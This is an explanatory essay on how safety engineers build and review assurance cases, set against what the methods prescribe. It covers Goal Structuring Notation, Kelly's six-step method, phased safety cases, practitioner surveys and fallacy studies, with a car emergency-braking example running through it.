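# How safety engineers use assurance cases in practice, compared with what the methods prescribe

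## What is an assurance case, and how should one be made?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated setting. The property can be security, reliability or anything else that a customer or regulator wants to be sure of. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case, the usual name on the railways and in defence. The system can be almost anything people design and run, such as a signalling installation, an aircraft, a piece of software or a set of operating procedures.

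Safety cases came out of industrial disasters. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, points to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Under the older approach, regulators wrote detailed rules, such as construction codes, and a company claimed safety by following them. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, explains why this came to look inadequate after Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash. The companies had safety standards and people who worried about safety, but they could not show that anyone had thought the dangers through systematically. A safety case requires the company to work out for itself why its system is safe and then persuade somebody else.

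In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra grant that following rules works well in a stable field, where the rules are based on long experience. They recommend explicit argument where technology changes too fast for such experience to build up. The two approaches can also be combined, since a safety case can include compliance with a standard as part of its argument.

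Nobody can show that a system is absolutely safe, so a safety case claims only that it is acceptably safe for a particular use. Kelly gives the example of a house brick, whose safety is hard to argue for without knowing what someone will do with it. In Britain, "acceptably safe" usually means that the risks are tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company meets the ALARP test when any further reduction in risk would cost grossly more than it is worth.

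A safety case report is a document summarising a safety case at one date. The British Ministry of Defence's guidance for equipment projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), distinguishes the case, which is the argument and its body of evidence, from the report, which summarises both and records progress. Many engineers still call the document a "safety case". Kelly thinks this habit does harm, because a company can have a report with all the expected headings but no safety case, if the report contains no chain of reasoning.

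The terms "hazard log" and "independent safety assessor" also recur in every sector. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. The hazard log is the running record of the hazards engineers have identified, the controls on each, and whether each hazard is closed. The report only summarises this log. An independent safety assessor is a person or firm outside the project that judges whether the case is sound.

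### Claim, argument and evidence

Bishop and Bloomfield (1998), in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, divide a case into parts that almost everyone now uses. A claim is an assertion about the system or part of it. Evidence, such as test results, analyses and records of use, is what the claim ultimately rests on. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The scheme goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s described how people justify conclusions they cannot prove with certainty.

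Arguments differ in strength. A deterministic argument applies fixed rules to reach a yes-or-no answer, as when an engineer tests every possible input to a small circuit. A probabilistic argument produces a number, such as a failure rate. A qualitative argument relies on indirect evidence, such as the staff's experience or their compliance with a quality standard. Bishop and colleagues prefer them in that order, other things being equal. An assurance case can also give two independent arguments for the same claim, so that the claim still has support if one is flawed.

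Authors tend to leave out the argument. Kelly describes cases with hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams that trace how failures combine to cause a hazard) and almost no explanation of how they bear on safety, so the reader has to guess. He doesn't count such cases. He bases the observation on his own work as a reviewer, and he checked it in conversation with other practitioners.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that its car's automatic emergency braking is acceptably safe on public roads at speeds up to 80 km/h. This function applies the brakes when the car's sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted. The manufacturer's engineers identify two hazards. The car may brake without cause and be hit by the vehicle behind, or it may fail to brake when someone is in its path. The argument is that these are the only credible hazards and that the risk from each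 is low enough.

The engineers have two kinds of evidence about braking without cause. They drove test cars in which the software recorded each moment it would have braked, without applying the brakes, and they checked those moments against video. They also tested the function by feeding false signals to the radar and the camera. Their evidence about failing to brake comes from track tests with dummy cars and dummy pedestrians, and from a fault tree of the ways a brake command could get lost.

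A more sensitive detector misses fewer pedestrians but brakes for more shadows, so reducing one hazard increases the other. The silent-running records and the track tests must therefore come from the same software with the same settings, or the two halves of the case describe different systems. A mismatch is much easier to notice in a written argument than in two piles of test reports.

Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, is a diagram language for such arguments. Researchers at the University of York devised it in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, now maintains its definition. The braking case would contain these elements:

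| GSN element | Shape | Text in the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 (top claim) | Rectangle | Emergency braking is acceptably safe on public roads up to 80 km/h |
| Context C1 | Rounded box | Design specification of the braking function |
| Strategy S1 | Parallelogram | Argument over each hazard in the hazard log |
| Context C2 | Rounded box | Hazard log for the braking function |
| Assumption A1 | Oval marked "A" | The hazard log contains every credible hazard |
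| Goal G2 | Rectangle | The risk of braking without cause is acceptably low |
| Solutions Sn1, Sn2 (evidence for G2) | Circles | Silent-running records; false-signal test results |
| Goal G3 | Rectangle | The risk of failing to brake is acceptably low |
| Solutions Sn3, Sn4 (evidence for G3) | Circles | Track test results; fault tree for lost brake commands |

Lines with solid arrowheads mean "supported by". They run from G1 through the strategy to G2 and G3, and from each of those to its evidence. Lines with hollow arrowheads attach the context and the assumption. The SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets grammatical rules for the text in the boxes. A goal must be a full sentence that could be true or false. A solution is only a noun phrase, since a test report is not itself a claim and becomes evidence only when someone uses it to support one. No goal may support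 itself, even indirectly. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument that the author hasn't developed yet.

A diagram records what its author asserts, and readers have to decide whether to believe it. The SCSC standard makes clear that even a tidy diagram proves nothing. But it does give readers specific points to question, such as whether the track tests included rain or dusk, and why anyone should accept A1.

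Kelly published an outline of this kind for a car's whole braking system, with more strands than the example. One strand covers hazards, separating those of existing brakes from those the new design introduces. Another is the claim that the system complies with the law, safety standards and best practice. The remaining strand is the claim that it improves on existing brakes, feature by feature. Drawing the outline immediately showed that the comparison needed a specific older system as its baseline and that "best practice" still had to be defined.

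### Kelly's six steps

Tim Kelly set out a procedure for building GSN arguments in his doctoral thesis at York in 1998. Both the SCSC and Hawkins still teach it. The author works from the top down:

1. Identify the claims to support. The author writes the top claim as a proposition, at the level the reader cares about. "The radar meets its specification" starts too low, because the reader never learns why the radar matters.
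2. Define the basis on which the claims are stated. Which car, which roads, which speeds? A claim without its setting is neither true nor false.
3. Identify the strategy. Here the author asks what would convince a sceptical reader. Common answers are to divide the claim by hazard or by subsystem, or to restate it in terms closer to the evidence.
4. Define the basis on which the strategy is stated. "Each hazard in the hazard log" needs a pointer to the log itself, and any assumption about it belongs in the open.
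5. Elaborate the strategy. The author writes out the new claims that the strategy calls for, one for each hazard in the braking example, and takes each of them back to step 1.
6. Identify the solution. Once a claim is plain enough for evidence to settle it directly, the author cites the evidence and that branch ends.

Followers of the method differ on how to define "safe" in the top claim. The SCSC standard lets an author leave it undefined, on the ground that the whole argument underneath is the definition. In his own worked example, Hawkins attaches a context box that defines "adequately safe" as every risk reduced to the ALARP level. His choice seems better where a regulator has already set a threshold, since it leaves the author less room to choose a meaning that suits the evidence.

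Often the evidence at the bottom is missing or too narrow. Suppose the track tests took place only on dry roads. Under the SCSC standard, engineers who cannot get more evidence should narrow the claim directly above it, then work back up and revise every claim that depended on that one. G3 and G1 both become claims about dry roads. The manufacturer now has to test on wet roads or accept a case that covers only dry ones.

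An engineer can also build an assurance case from the bottom up, by starting with the existing evidence and working out which claims it can support. The SCSC offers this method as a concession to projects that ran their tests and analyses without planning to write a case. The standard justifies it on the ground that a late argument is better than reports with no argument.

### Challenging the case from inside

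An author can follow all six steps and still produce a bad case, because people who set out to support a claim will usually find support. Hawkins calls this confirmation bias and lists it among the common weaknesses of current practice, along with writing the case after the design is complete and treating it as a paperwork exercise. He doubts that new notations or tools will fix these problems. He proposes interrupting Kelly's procedure after each level of the argument, so that the author asks what could make it false before going deeper.

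His example is an insulin pump whose hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The challenges he raises are mundane. The pump that leaves the factory may not match the design document, someone may modify it, and hospital staff may use it in ways the manual does not cover. Earlier pumps have also caused allergic reactions to their materials, a hazard missing from the log.

Hawkins gives the author five ways to respond to a challenge. The author can rebut it, as the pump's developers do with tests showing that nobody can tamper with the device. Or the challenge may force a change to the design or the argument: allergic reactions go into the log and get a claim of their own. A doubt about a document, such as the design specification, calls for an extra argument about how engineers produced and checked it. A doubt about use calls for claims about training and audits, which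 the hospital will have to keep true. For problems that nobody can yet rule out, the author sets up monitoring that would reveal them. The author then keeps a record of the challenge and the response, so that later readers can see that somebody asked. (Engineers call a recorded reason for doubt a defeater.)

Hawkins also wants authors to separate arguments about the system from arguments about the evidence. For example, "The car stops for a pedestrian at 40 km/h" belongs in the main argument, and "The instruments on the test track were accurate" belongs in a side argument linked to it. Bishop and colleagues make a similar distinction between claims about the system and claims about the quality of the case. Hawkins observes that mixing the two kinds of argument makes the case long and often rambling, and readers lose track of the hazards.

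Hawkins's method keeps outside review alongside self-criticism. Reviewers who took no part in writing the case may know of failures elsewhere, and they notice assumptions that its writers no longer see. He accepts colleagues from the same company as reviewers, as well as auditors, regulators and customers. This is a looser test of independence than an independent safety assessor has to meet. He objects to leaving all the doubting to reviewers, because if only they look for faults, and only at the end, the developers learn to argue for whatever they have already built.

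So far there is little evidence for this method. Hawkins has published it with one simplified example, and lists trials by independent developers on complex systems as future work.

### A case that grows with the design

The methods' strongest requirement concerns when the safety case is written. Engineers used to write it after design and analysis were complete, and Kelly lists the problems this caused. Some teams found that there was no satisfactory argument for what they had built, and had to redesign or even scrap it. Others could not add a feature to rule out a failure because the design was already fixed, so they made the weaker argument that the failure was improbable. Teams also lost the reasons for early design decisions because nobody wrote them down at the time.

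Kelly's one detailed example is a waste-treatment project at Sellafield, the British nuclear site. The designers developed a firm proposal and then passed it to the safety department, which found hazards that made a convincing safety case impossible. The designers redesigned the plant, again without considering the safety case, and the new proposal had other serious problems. Only the third redesign, which treated the needs of the safety case as design requirements from the start, produced an acceptable plant. One project is not much to generalise from, though Kelly remarks that few practitioners are willing to publicise such failures.

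The alternative is to issue the case in versions. Kelly takes three from a British defence standard for software:

- The preliminary safety case appears once the requirements are settled and before detailed design. It sets out the main hazards, the planned argument and the kinds of evidence the team expects to gather.
- The interim safety case follows the initial design and the first validation work. The argument now reflects what the engineers have learned about the actual system.
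- The operational safety case comes just before the system enters service, with the complete evidence.

A preliminary safety case, written when the system hardly exists, lets the customer or regulator object to the approach while changing it is still cheap. If the assessor of the braking function thinks silent running on motorways reveals little about city streets, the developer can find out before the test cars have driven for a year. Kelly, Bate and colleagues, in *Building a Preliminary Safety Case*, present producing the safety case in phases as a way for aerospace projects to manage the risks of certification. The number of versions varies. The operators of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to present one case before loading fuel, another before generating power and a third before sending any to the grid.

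A preliminary case necessarily contains claims that have no evidence yet. The SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) accepts such claims as statements of intent, but warns that they can become self-fulfilling prophecies. A team that has committed to showing a claim is true will design tests that support it. The guidance therefore asks for critical review of the planned tests, and for tests designed to find evidence against the claim.

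Bishop and Bloomfield go further than a schedule of versions and want work on the safety case to be part of development itself. They trace many problems to the attitude that the case is a "bolt-on" accessory. They say engineers comparing candidate designs should sketch a safety case for each and count the cost of arguing that it is safe as well as the cost of building it. A simple design made of familiar components may then be preferable, even if a cleverer one performs better. Making the safety argument can take a lot of work. Assessing the software of the computer-based protection system at Canada's Darlington nuclear plant took about 50 person-years, probably more than writing it did, and delayed the start of the reactor.

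Bishop and Bloomfield also want the case to be maintained for as long as the system is in use. When a system is approved, its case usually contains plausible but unchecked assumptions about matters such as how often a component fails. The braking case, for instance, might assume a failure rate for the radar. They would have the regulator accept the system conditionally, and have the operator monitor those assumptions in service and collect field data on them. The structure of the argument should stay much the same over the years while the evidence is updated. For example, engineers would replace the planned level of test coverage with the level they achieved, and a predicted failure rate with the observed one. When the system is modified, they would re-examine the parts of the argument that the change affects.

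### Patterns and modules

Safety arguments often share a structure, and GSN has two extensions that make use of this. An argument pattern is a reusable outline with blanks. The braking argument could become a simple pattern with a claim that a system is acceptably safe, a strategy over its hazards, and one claim for each hazard. Extra symbols mark the parts that an author may repeat, omit or choose between. A pattern should come with notes on where it applies and what commonly goes wrong with it, because an author might fill in the blanks for a system that the pattern does not fit.

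Modular cases divide a large argument into linked pieces with separate owners. A carmaker that buys its radar can cite a claim from the supplier's module instead of repeating the supplier's argument. But the carmaker is then also asserting that the conditions assumed in the two modules are compatible. If the supplier's claim holds only down to −10 °C and the car is sold in northern Sweden, where it gets colder, the link fails even though both modules are sound. Similarly, a supplier cannreally claim that its component is safe, because that depends on how the buyer uses it. Bishop and colleagues suggest that the supplier make a more limited claim, that the component "does what it says on the tin", and that the buyer argue that it suits the application and does not interfere with anything else.

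### What standards require, and what the methods prescribe

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, requires a safety case. EN 50129 requires one for electronic railway signalling systems and fixes its structure. In British defence, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), better known as Defence Standard 00-056, requires one from contractors, and the military aviation regulation *RA1205 Issue 8* requires one for each air system.

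A legal or contractual duty to have a case leaves open how well anyone makes it. The methods rest mostly on the experience of people who write and review cases for a living, and they agree closely on what engineers should do:

1. Start early. Outline the argument before detailed design, while the team can still design a hazard out.
2. Make the argument explicit. Write down why the evidence supports each claim, in GSN or in clear prose, with the setting and the assumptions.
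3. Look for reasons it may be wrong. The authors do this themselves, at every level of the argument, and they keep evidence that counts against a claim.
4. Have it judged independently. The reviewers took no part in writing the case, and the authors act on what they find.
5. Update it at every change. That includes changes in how people use the system and in what engineers know about it, as well as changes to the design.
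6. Use it to make decisions. People consult the case when they choose a concept, decide whether to deploy, ask for more evidence or retire the system.

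## How do engineers build a case in practice?

Companies keep most assurance cases confidential, so nearly all the evidence on whether engineers follow these practices comes from questionnaires and interviews with the people who write the cases. The smallest of these studies had nine participants and the largest had 124.

### Who answered the questions

The main source on what goes into a case is a 2012 survey, which Nair, De La Vara and colleagues (2015) report in *Evidence management for compliance of critical systems with safety standards*. They asked people who work on safety-critical computer systems what they used as evidence, how they organised and judged it, and what they found difficult. The 52 respondents came from 15 countries and 11 fields, with fewer than five people per field on average, so the survey gives a rough picture of safety engineering as a whole but little information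 about any single industry, such as rail.

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed fewer people at greater length for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). They invited 39 practitioners and six academics who had built cases for industry, but only nine accepted: two software developers, two safety analysts, a research engineer, two assessors from a US federal certifying agency and two university researchers. Each interview took 45 to 60 minutes. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes, another applied the same themes independently, and the team dropped any theme on which the two analyses didn't agree well.

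In the mid-2010s, 31 practitioners answered a questionnaire about combining safety work with agile development, in which programmers build and test software in short cycles. Of these, 27 had worked on safety-critical systems and 24 had used agile methods. The researchers had considerable trouble finding people who knew both.

In a study published in 2022, a different group of 31 people described how their work on assurance cases connects with requirements engineering, which means working out and writing down what a system must do. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, ResearchGate, mailing lists and email, and asked about the previous five years. They sought people from projects that produce assurance cases, so the answers can't be used to estimate how many projects do without one.

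### Why engineers write a case

Seven of the nine people whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed valued assurance cases for communication. One of the federal assessors said a case let a manufacturer explain a design "to somebody who doesn't know anything about it", and let the agency point to exactly what it found unconvincing. Three people, including both developers, said that writing the case made a team think harder. A safety analyst described writing down an assumption and then wondering whether anyone had evidence for it. The two interviewees with the most experience of assurance cases said that a case can support a safety argument for a new kind of system, where no rules exist yet.

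Afterwards the interviewees rated these benefits from 1 to 5. Communication and thinking harder both averaged 3.86, which is possible only if seven of the nine gave a rating. Usefulness for new systems averaged 3.71.

Many engineers also write a case because they have to. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, asks makers of infusion pumps to submit one for approval. When other researchers interviewed 19 practitioners in 2024, 12 named compliance as a motive. In the agile survey, 23 of the 30 people who answered the question agreed that compliance with standards is important, but only three agreed that it is the primary objective of software safety assurance. An engineer can write a case to satisfy a rule and still believe it has a better purpose, so these figures are compatible, but they don't show which purpose engineers put first when a deadline is close.

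A case may also have several audiences. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid observed in the 1990s paper *Safety Case Development* that a customer weighs safety against cost and function while a regulator cares mainly about safety, and that an author who tries to serve both can end up with muddled reasoning. Lawyers are another possible audience. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) describes a workshop at a large carmaker where staff proposed uses for security cases. One of the five uses that the company's experts ranked highest was for the person responsible for legal risk.

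### Early start or late assembly

Wilson and colleagues drew on experience in the aerospace, car, nuclear and rail industries. They saw that engineers often left the case until they had built the system, then treated it as a matter of presentation. Kelly later criticised the same practice. Some industries were already moving towards submitting the case in phases, which Wilson and colleagues welcomed because it encouraged companies to produce the case as they developed the system and reduced the companies' economic risks.

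Practitioners now overwhelmingly endorse the early start, at least as a principle. The agile survey offered respondents a series of statements and five possible answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Several of those statements bear on how engineers build a case. The table combines mild and strong answers:

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case development is an ongoing activity throughout the lifecycle | 27 | 3 | 1 |
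| The safety case needs attention only at the end, after development | 1 | 1 | 29 |
| Assurance difficulties discovered late have caused significant cost and time overruns | 29 | 1 | 1 |
| Teams identify and manage safety problems early, as they arise | 14 | 5 | 12 |
| The development process matters less than the finished software | 12 | 7 | 12 |

Almost all respondents agree with the first two statements, which are about what people should do. But the same people split almost evenly on the statement about finding problems early, which describes what happens in practice. This gap between principle and experience is the most informative result in the survey, but it is only indirect evidence about safety cases, because a team can find hazards early and still write the argument late.

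The respondents liked agile development, which builds things a piece at a time, so they were likely to favour building a safety case the same way. Their answers about overruns are harder to dismiss, since 25 of the 31 strongly agreed that late discoveries had been costly.

Seven of the nine people Cheng and colleagues interviewed gave much the same advice, recommending an early start and frequent updates. One safety analyst's team had done this on an aerospace system, starting the case at the concept stage and tracing each safety concern through the specifications and architecture to the test reports. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that early integration is "rarely practiced in the real world". They had no count of projects to support this, so it is best read as an informed opinion.

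Their interviews do suggest why a late case is hard to write. Interviewees complained of flawed safety requirements, thin test coverage and gaps in traceability (the recorded links from each requirement to the design and the tests). In the earlier emergency braking example, if nobody linked the requirement to stop for a pedestrian at 40 km/h to particular track tests, whoever writes the case has to search the test archive and guess which runs are relevant. Some of those runs may have used an older version of the software. An engineer who notices this during development can repeat the tests, but one who notices it just before launch may be tempted to word the case so that it hides the gap.

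Practitioners who had combined assurance with requirements work said they found out sooner what evidence they would need and set up traceability earlier. They thought the best times to work on the case were when the team writes the specification and when it considers a change request. Engineers are already making decisions at both points, so the case has a chance of influencing what they decide.

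Researchers still see a need to argue for starting the safety case early. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) adds a safety-argument layer to an existing design process for automated vehicles, partly to correct what it calls misconceptions about where in development such arguments belong. Wilson and colleagues had proposed building the case in parallel with the system about three decades earlier. Academics propose new processes for many reasons, but this one would have little point if the industry already built cases this way.

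### What stays in people's heads

It is harder to establish who writes a case. Cheng and colleagues' interviewees thought that almost anyone could read a GSN diagram, but that composing a convincing argument took special skill and long experience. Few people have both. The interviewees' remedy was to have others, including outside reviewers and colleagues who don't write software, discuss the argument until they agreed on it.

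Wilson and colleagues noticed that a safety case often depends on a few key individuals who know why the team chose one design over another and which assumptions it made. The document leaves out much of this knowledge. More than twenty years later, Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2019), in *System Safety Practice*, surveyed 124 safety practitioners, mostly in Europe. Respondents generally agreed that safety decisions depend mainly on expert opinion and project memory.

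Expert opinion is unavoidable in safety work, but an expert's reasons can be lost when she leaves if nobody has written them down. Suppose one engineer knows that the braking team rejected a cheaper radar because it lost track of motorcycles. If she leaves and nobody has recorded this in the case, her successor may approve the same radar to save money.

### Explicit argument or narrative report

Wilson and colleagues found that a safety case was usually one long document that summarised and referred to others. To follow the reasoning, they had to annotate the text and add their own cross-references, and they often found a convincing argument this way. Some calculations lacked their formulas or assumptions, so when the input data changed, an engineer had to reconstruct the method before redoing the calculation. They also found surprising inconsistencies between different safety analyses of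 the same system.

They were developing GSN at the time, along with software to support it, so they had an interest in finding fault with prose. But they said that most of the cases they saw were probably sound, thanks to the engineers' skill. They complained that a reader couldn't easily tell whether a case was sound.

The 2012 survey doesn't show how often engineers write the argument down. Nair and colleagues found that engineers used text more often than graphical notation to organise their evidence, but some of that text may have contained an explicit argument that stated a claim, gave the reasons for it and named the test report. Diagrams can also leave out an important assumption. Someone would have to read the text to find out whether it contained the argument.

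People who use diagrams often use them sparingly. Five of Cheng and colleagues' nine interviewees recommended combining them with prose and tables. One analyst draws a small GSN diagram of the overall argument and then explains the details in writing, so that readers who reach a table already know what it supports. One reason to use diagrams sparingly is that large cases are hard to navigate. Interviewees rated this as the most important challenge and said it was worst in graphical form. The braking example needed 11 boxes for two hazards. A case with 100 hazards, drawn the same way with two pieces of evidence for each, would need 305.

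### Has graphical notation spread?

Of the 19 practitioners interviewed in 2024, 17 were familiar with graphical notation, whereas text was the more common choice in Nair and colleagues' 2012 survey. These results don't show a rapid rise in the use of graphical notation, mainly because the two studies asked about different things. The survey asked what people used, and plenty of engineers know a notation from a course or a conference without ever using it at work. It also asked about organising evidence, which an engineer can do with a spreadsheet or a list of documents whether or not the argument has a diagram.

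The studies also involved different people. Nair and colleagues surveyed practitioners who handle safety evidence, many of whom may never have written an assurance case. The 2024 interviews were about how to judge confidence in an assurance case, a subject that attracts specialists. Suppose that nine in ten specialists knew GSN and one in ten ordinary safety engineers used it, and that neither figure changed over those years. Researchers who surveyed ordinary engineers in 2012 would still have found GSN rare, and researchers who interviewed specialists in 2024 would have found it almost universal.

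The sample was also small. Even if the 19 people had been chosen at random from all practitioners, which they were not, 17 out of 19 would be compatible with a true share of about 67 to 99 per cent.

The two US assessors gave Cheng and colleagues a better hint of change. They said manufacturers had started to send them cases made with commercial assurance-case tools, some of which draw the argument as a diagram. This is evidence of use, since the assessors were describing documents they had received, but it covers only the companies that one agency regulates. Graphical notation may well have spread since 2012, though these studies don't show by how much.

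### Product evidence or proof of compliance

An engineer can argue that a system is safe because of how it behaves, typically using test results as evidence. An engineer can also argue that it is safe because its developers followed a recognised standard, usually supporting this with records of reviews, plans and procedures. The methods allow both but call for an argument that ultimately addresses how the system behaves, since developers can follow every procedure and still build something dangerous.

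According to Nair and colleagues, engineers most often use requirements specifications, design specifications, and the outputs of verification and validation (V&V) as evidence. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. V&V's frequent use is encouraging, because much of it consists of tests and analyses of the actual product. A specification describes what the designers intended, so it supports a safety argument only when other evidence shows that they built what they described.

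The ranking alone can't show what the evidence was used for. Nair and colleagues asked about evidence in the context of compliance with standards, but the same test report can be used to show compliance or to support a safety claim. For example, a manufacturer might use the braking function's track tests to meet a standard's requirement for tests on the complete vehicle, and a signed report that the tests took place may be enough for that. If the manufacturer also uses the tests to support the claim that the car stops for pedestrians, it matters whether they included children, dusk and wet roads.

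Engineers checking evidence can end up ticking off items instead of assessing what they show. Respondents to the 2012 survey often used checklists as well as expert judgement to assess evidence, and they mostly checked by hand whether it was complete. Nair, de la Vara and colleagues (2013) warn in *Management of Evidence for Compliance With Safety Standards*, an earlier report on the same survey, that so much manual work can be costly and prone to error. An engineer with several hundred documents to track can easily spend the available time making sure they all exist. The survey results don't establish whether this happens often.

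Practitioners in the agile survey split evenly on whether the development process matters less than the finished software (see the table above). *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure for automated vehicles with one argument about the product and another about the process that produced it. The process argument includes compliance with standards and laws, and separate arguments cover the context and the soundness of the reasoning. This structure lets a reader see at once if the process argument is much longer than the product argument. The proposal draws on the literature and the concerns of interested parties, so it is evidence of what the researchers think the field lacks rather than of what carmakers write.

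### Why real cases are hard to study

Cheng and colleagues' interviewees said that safety-critical industries are too sensitive for companies to share many real cases, so newcomers have few examples to learn from. Researchers face the same obstacle, and some respond by gathering whatever examples are available. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill's 2015 report for NASA, *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation*, presents twelve uses of assurance cases from a range of fields and a scheme for classifying them. Standards and regulators call for cases on subjects as different as infusion pumps and radioactive waste management. But twelve chosen examples can't establish how common any practice is, and the cases a company is willing to share are probably among its better ones.

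Surveys have a similar problem because they rely on volunteers. Cheng and colleagues invited 45 people, and 36 didn't take part. Someone who answers a LinkedIn post about assurance cases probably cares about them more than the average engineer who writes them, and may well write better ones. The figures for good practice are therefore likely to be too high. Admissions of bad practice deserve more weight for the same reason, although people with a grievance also volunteer.

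Respondents also know the expected answer, because standards and training courses have prescribed an early start for decades, and agreeing is easy. Even an honest answer about the past five years depends on memory, and an engineer may remember the kick-off meeting where the team sketched an argument better than the eighteen months when nobody looked at it.

Finally, the surveys count practitioners rather than cases. An engineer who has written one case counts as much as an assessor who has read fifty, and several respondents may have worked on the same project. We therefore can't infer from the finding that nine in ten practitioners say the case should grow with the design what proportion of cases do.

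Dated drafts would be better evidence than another questionnaire. If the first version of the braking case is older than the detailed design, the team started early. If later versions contain claims that engineers narrowed after a bad test, the evidence affected the argument. Most companies keep old versions of their documents, and a researcher could learn a good deal from the dates and a list of the changed claims without seeing the confidential design.

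## How is a case reviewed?

The developer normally reviews the case first, and then a certification authority, a customer or an independent safety assessor decides whether to accept it. These outside reviewers know less about the system than the people who wrote the case, and they have a lot to read. A safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025).

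Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to help reviewers, known collectively as confidence assessment methods. These range from a set order for reading the argument to probability calculations. Practitioners use the simple methods and mostly avoid the calculations, and the evidence so far supports that choice.

### Reading the argument in stages

Kelly published a review procedure in 2007, and the GSN standard has since adopted it. It has four stages, each harder than the one before:

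1. Understand the argument. The reviewer finds the claims, the evidence and the links between them, and annotates the document wherever a link is unclear.
2. Check its form. The reviewer looks for circular arguments, claims with nothing under them, and evidence that has no obvious role.
3. Check that it says enough. Each statement should be complete and unambiguous, with supporting documents that explain the context.
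4. Criticise it. The reviewer asks whether the premises, taken together, are enough to justify the conclusion, and looks for reasons why they might not be.

In the emergency braking case, a reviewer at the second stage would notice if there was no evidence that a hazard had been controlled. She wouldn't ask until the fourth stage whether tests with dummies on a track are good evidence of how the system would respond to a child stepping out between parked cars.

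Kelly warned that many reviewers use up their effort at the first stage, extracting the argument from a long document. He called this work "industrial archaeology" and thought it could lead reviewers to comment on the presentation rather than the reasoning.

A checklist is less work. The reviewer compares the case with a list of questions, such as whether every hazard in the log has a claim. Two reviewers will probably give similar answers, but a bad case can pass. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found an example in a published method for scoring a hazard log. The method has four questions: whether the person checking the log is independent of the person who wrote it, whether the team's manager is identified, whether attendance records exist for the hazard workshops, and whether there is information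 on the staff's competence. Suppose the two engineers work independently and have attended the workshops, but their manager has documented that both are incompetent. The answer to every question is still yes, because the manager's record counts as information on the staff's competence.

### How much a careful reader finds

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues tried to find out how often real safety arguments contain bad reasoning. They chose three public arguments that a non-specialist could follow. The first was that aircraft over Europe could safely fly with less vertical distance between them. The second was for a plan to store radioactive waste for at least ten million years in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. The third was a preliminary study for a single safety case covering all European airspace.

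Two of the researchers read each argument separately, marked whatever they thought was faulty, and then agreed on which of their comments identified real fallacies:

| Safety argument | Marked by reviewer A | Marked by reviewer B | Agreed total | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Swiss waste store | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole European airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

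The most common fault in the vertical separation argument was evidence that was irrelevant to the claim it was meant to support. For example, the claim that the design of the flight crew training was valid rested on four premises, but three of them stated only that somebody had specified parts of the training. The airspace study contained a more dangerous mistake. It argued that the whole airspace is safe because each region is safe, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next region.

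Both reviewers found the Swiss argument the most convincing of the three, but reviewer A objected that it relied on a panel of experts to choose which scenarios to analyse and didn't mention the scenarios the panel rejected.

The two reviewers had both found only eight of the 45 agreed fallacies. Part of the gap comes from how they counted. In the vertical separation argument, reviewer A flagged only the first few uses of one bad inference, while reviewer B flagged them all. Counting habits don't explain every disagreement, though, because each reviewer also found two ambiguous passages in that argument that the other did not flag.

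The airspace study allows a rough estimate of how many fallacies A and B both missed. B found four of the ten that A marked, or 40 per cent, and eight in all. If those eight were also 40 per cent of the fallacies in the argument, it contained 20, six more than A and B found between them. The true number may well be higher, because this calculation assumes that all the fallacies were equally easy to spot.

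Two reviewers and three arguments are a small sample for estimating a general rate. Two of the arguments were preliminary. A fallacy in the argument also doesn't mean the system is unsafe, and an air traffic expert might have filled in some of the missing premises without noticing. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on one reader, however careful. Greenwell and colleagues later compiled a list of 33 fallacies for safety engineers who have never studied logic.

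### Looking for defeaters

A reviewer can also try to prove the case wrong by searching for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, compare this to the search for hazards and want engineers to document it just as thoroughly. They distinguish two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence doesn't justify the claim, perhaps because there is too little of it or because it comes from an older version of the software. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. In the braking case, finding that all the track tests took place in daylight would undercut the claim that the car stops for pedestrians at dusk, while a dusk test in which the car hit the dummy would rebut it.

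To find undercutting defeaters, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. They borrow a measure from the philosophy of science. If c is the claim and e the evidence, the weight of the evidence is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a value near zero means that the evidence hardly helps.

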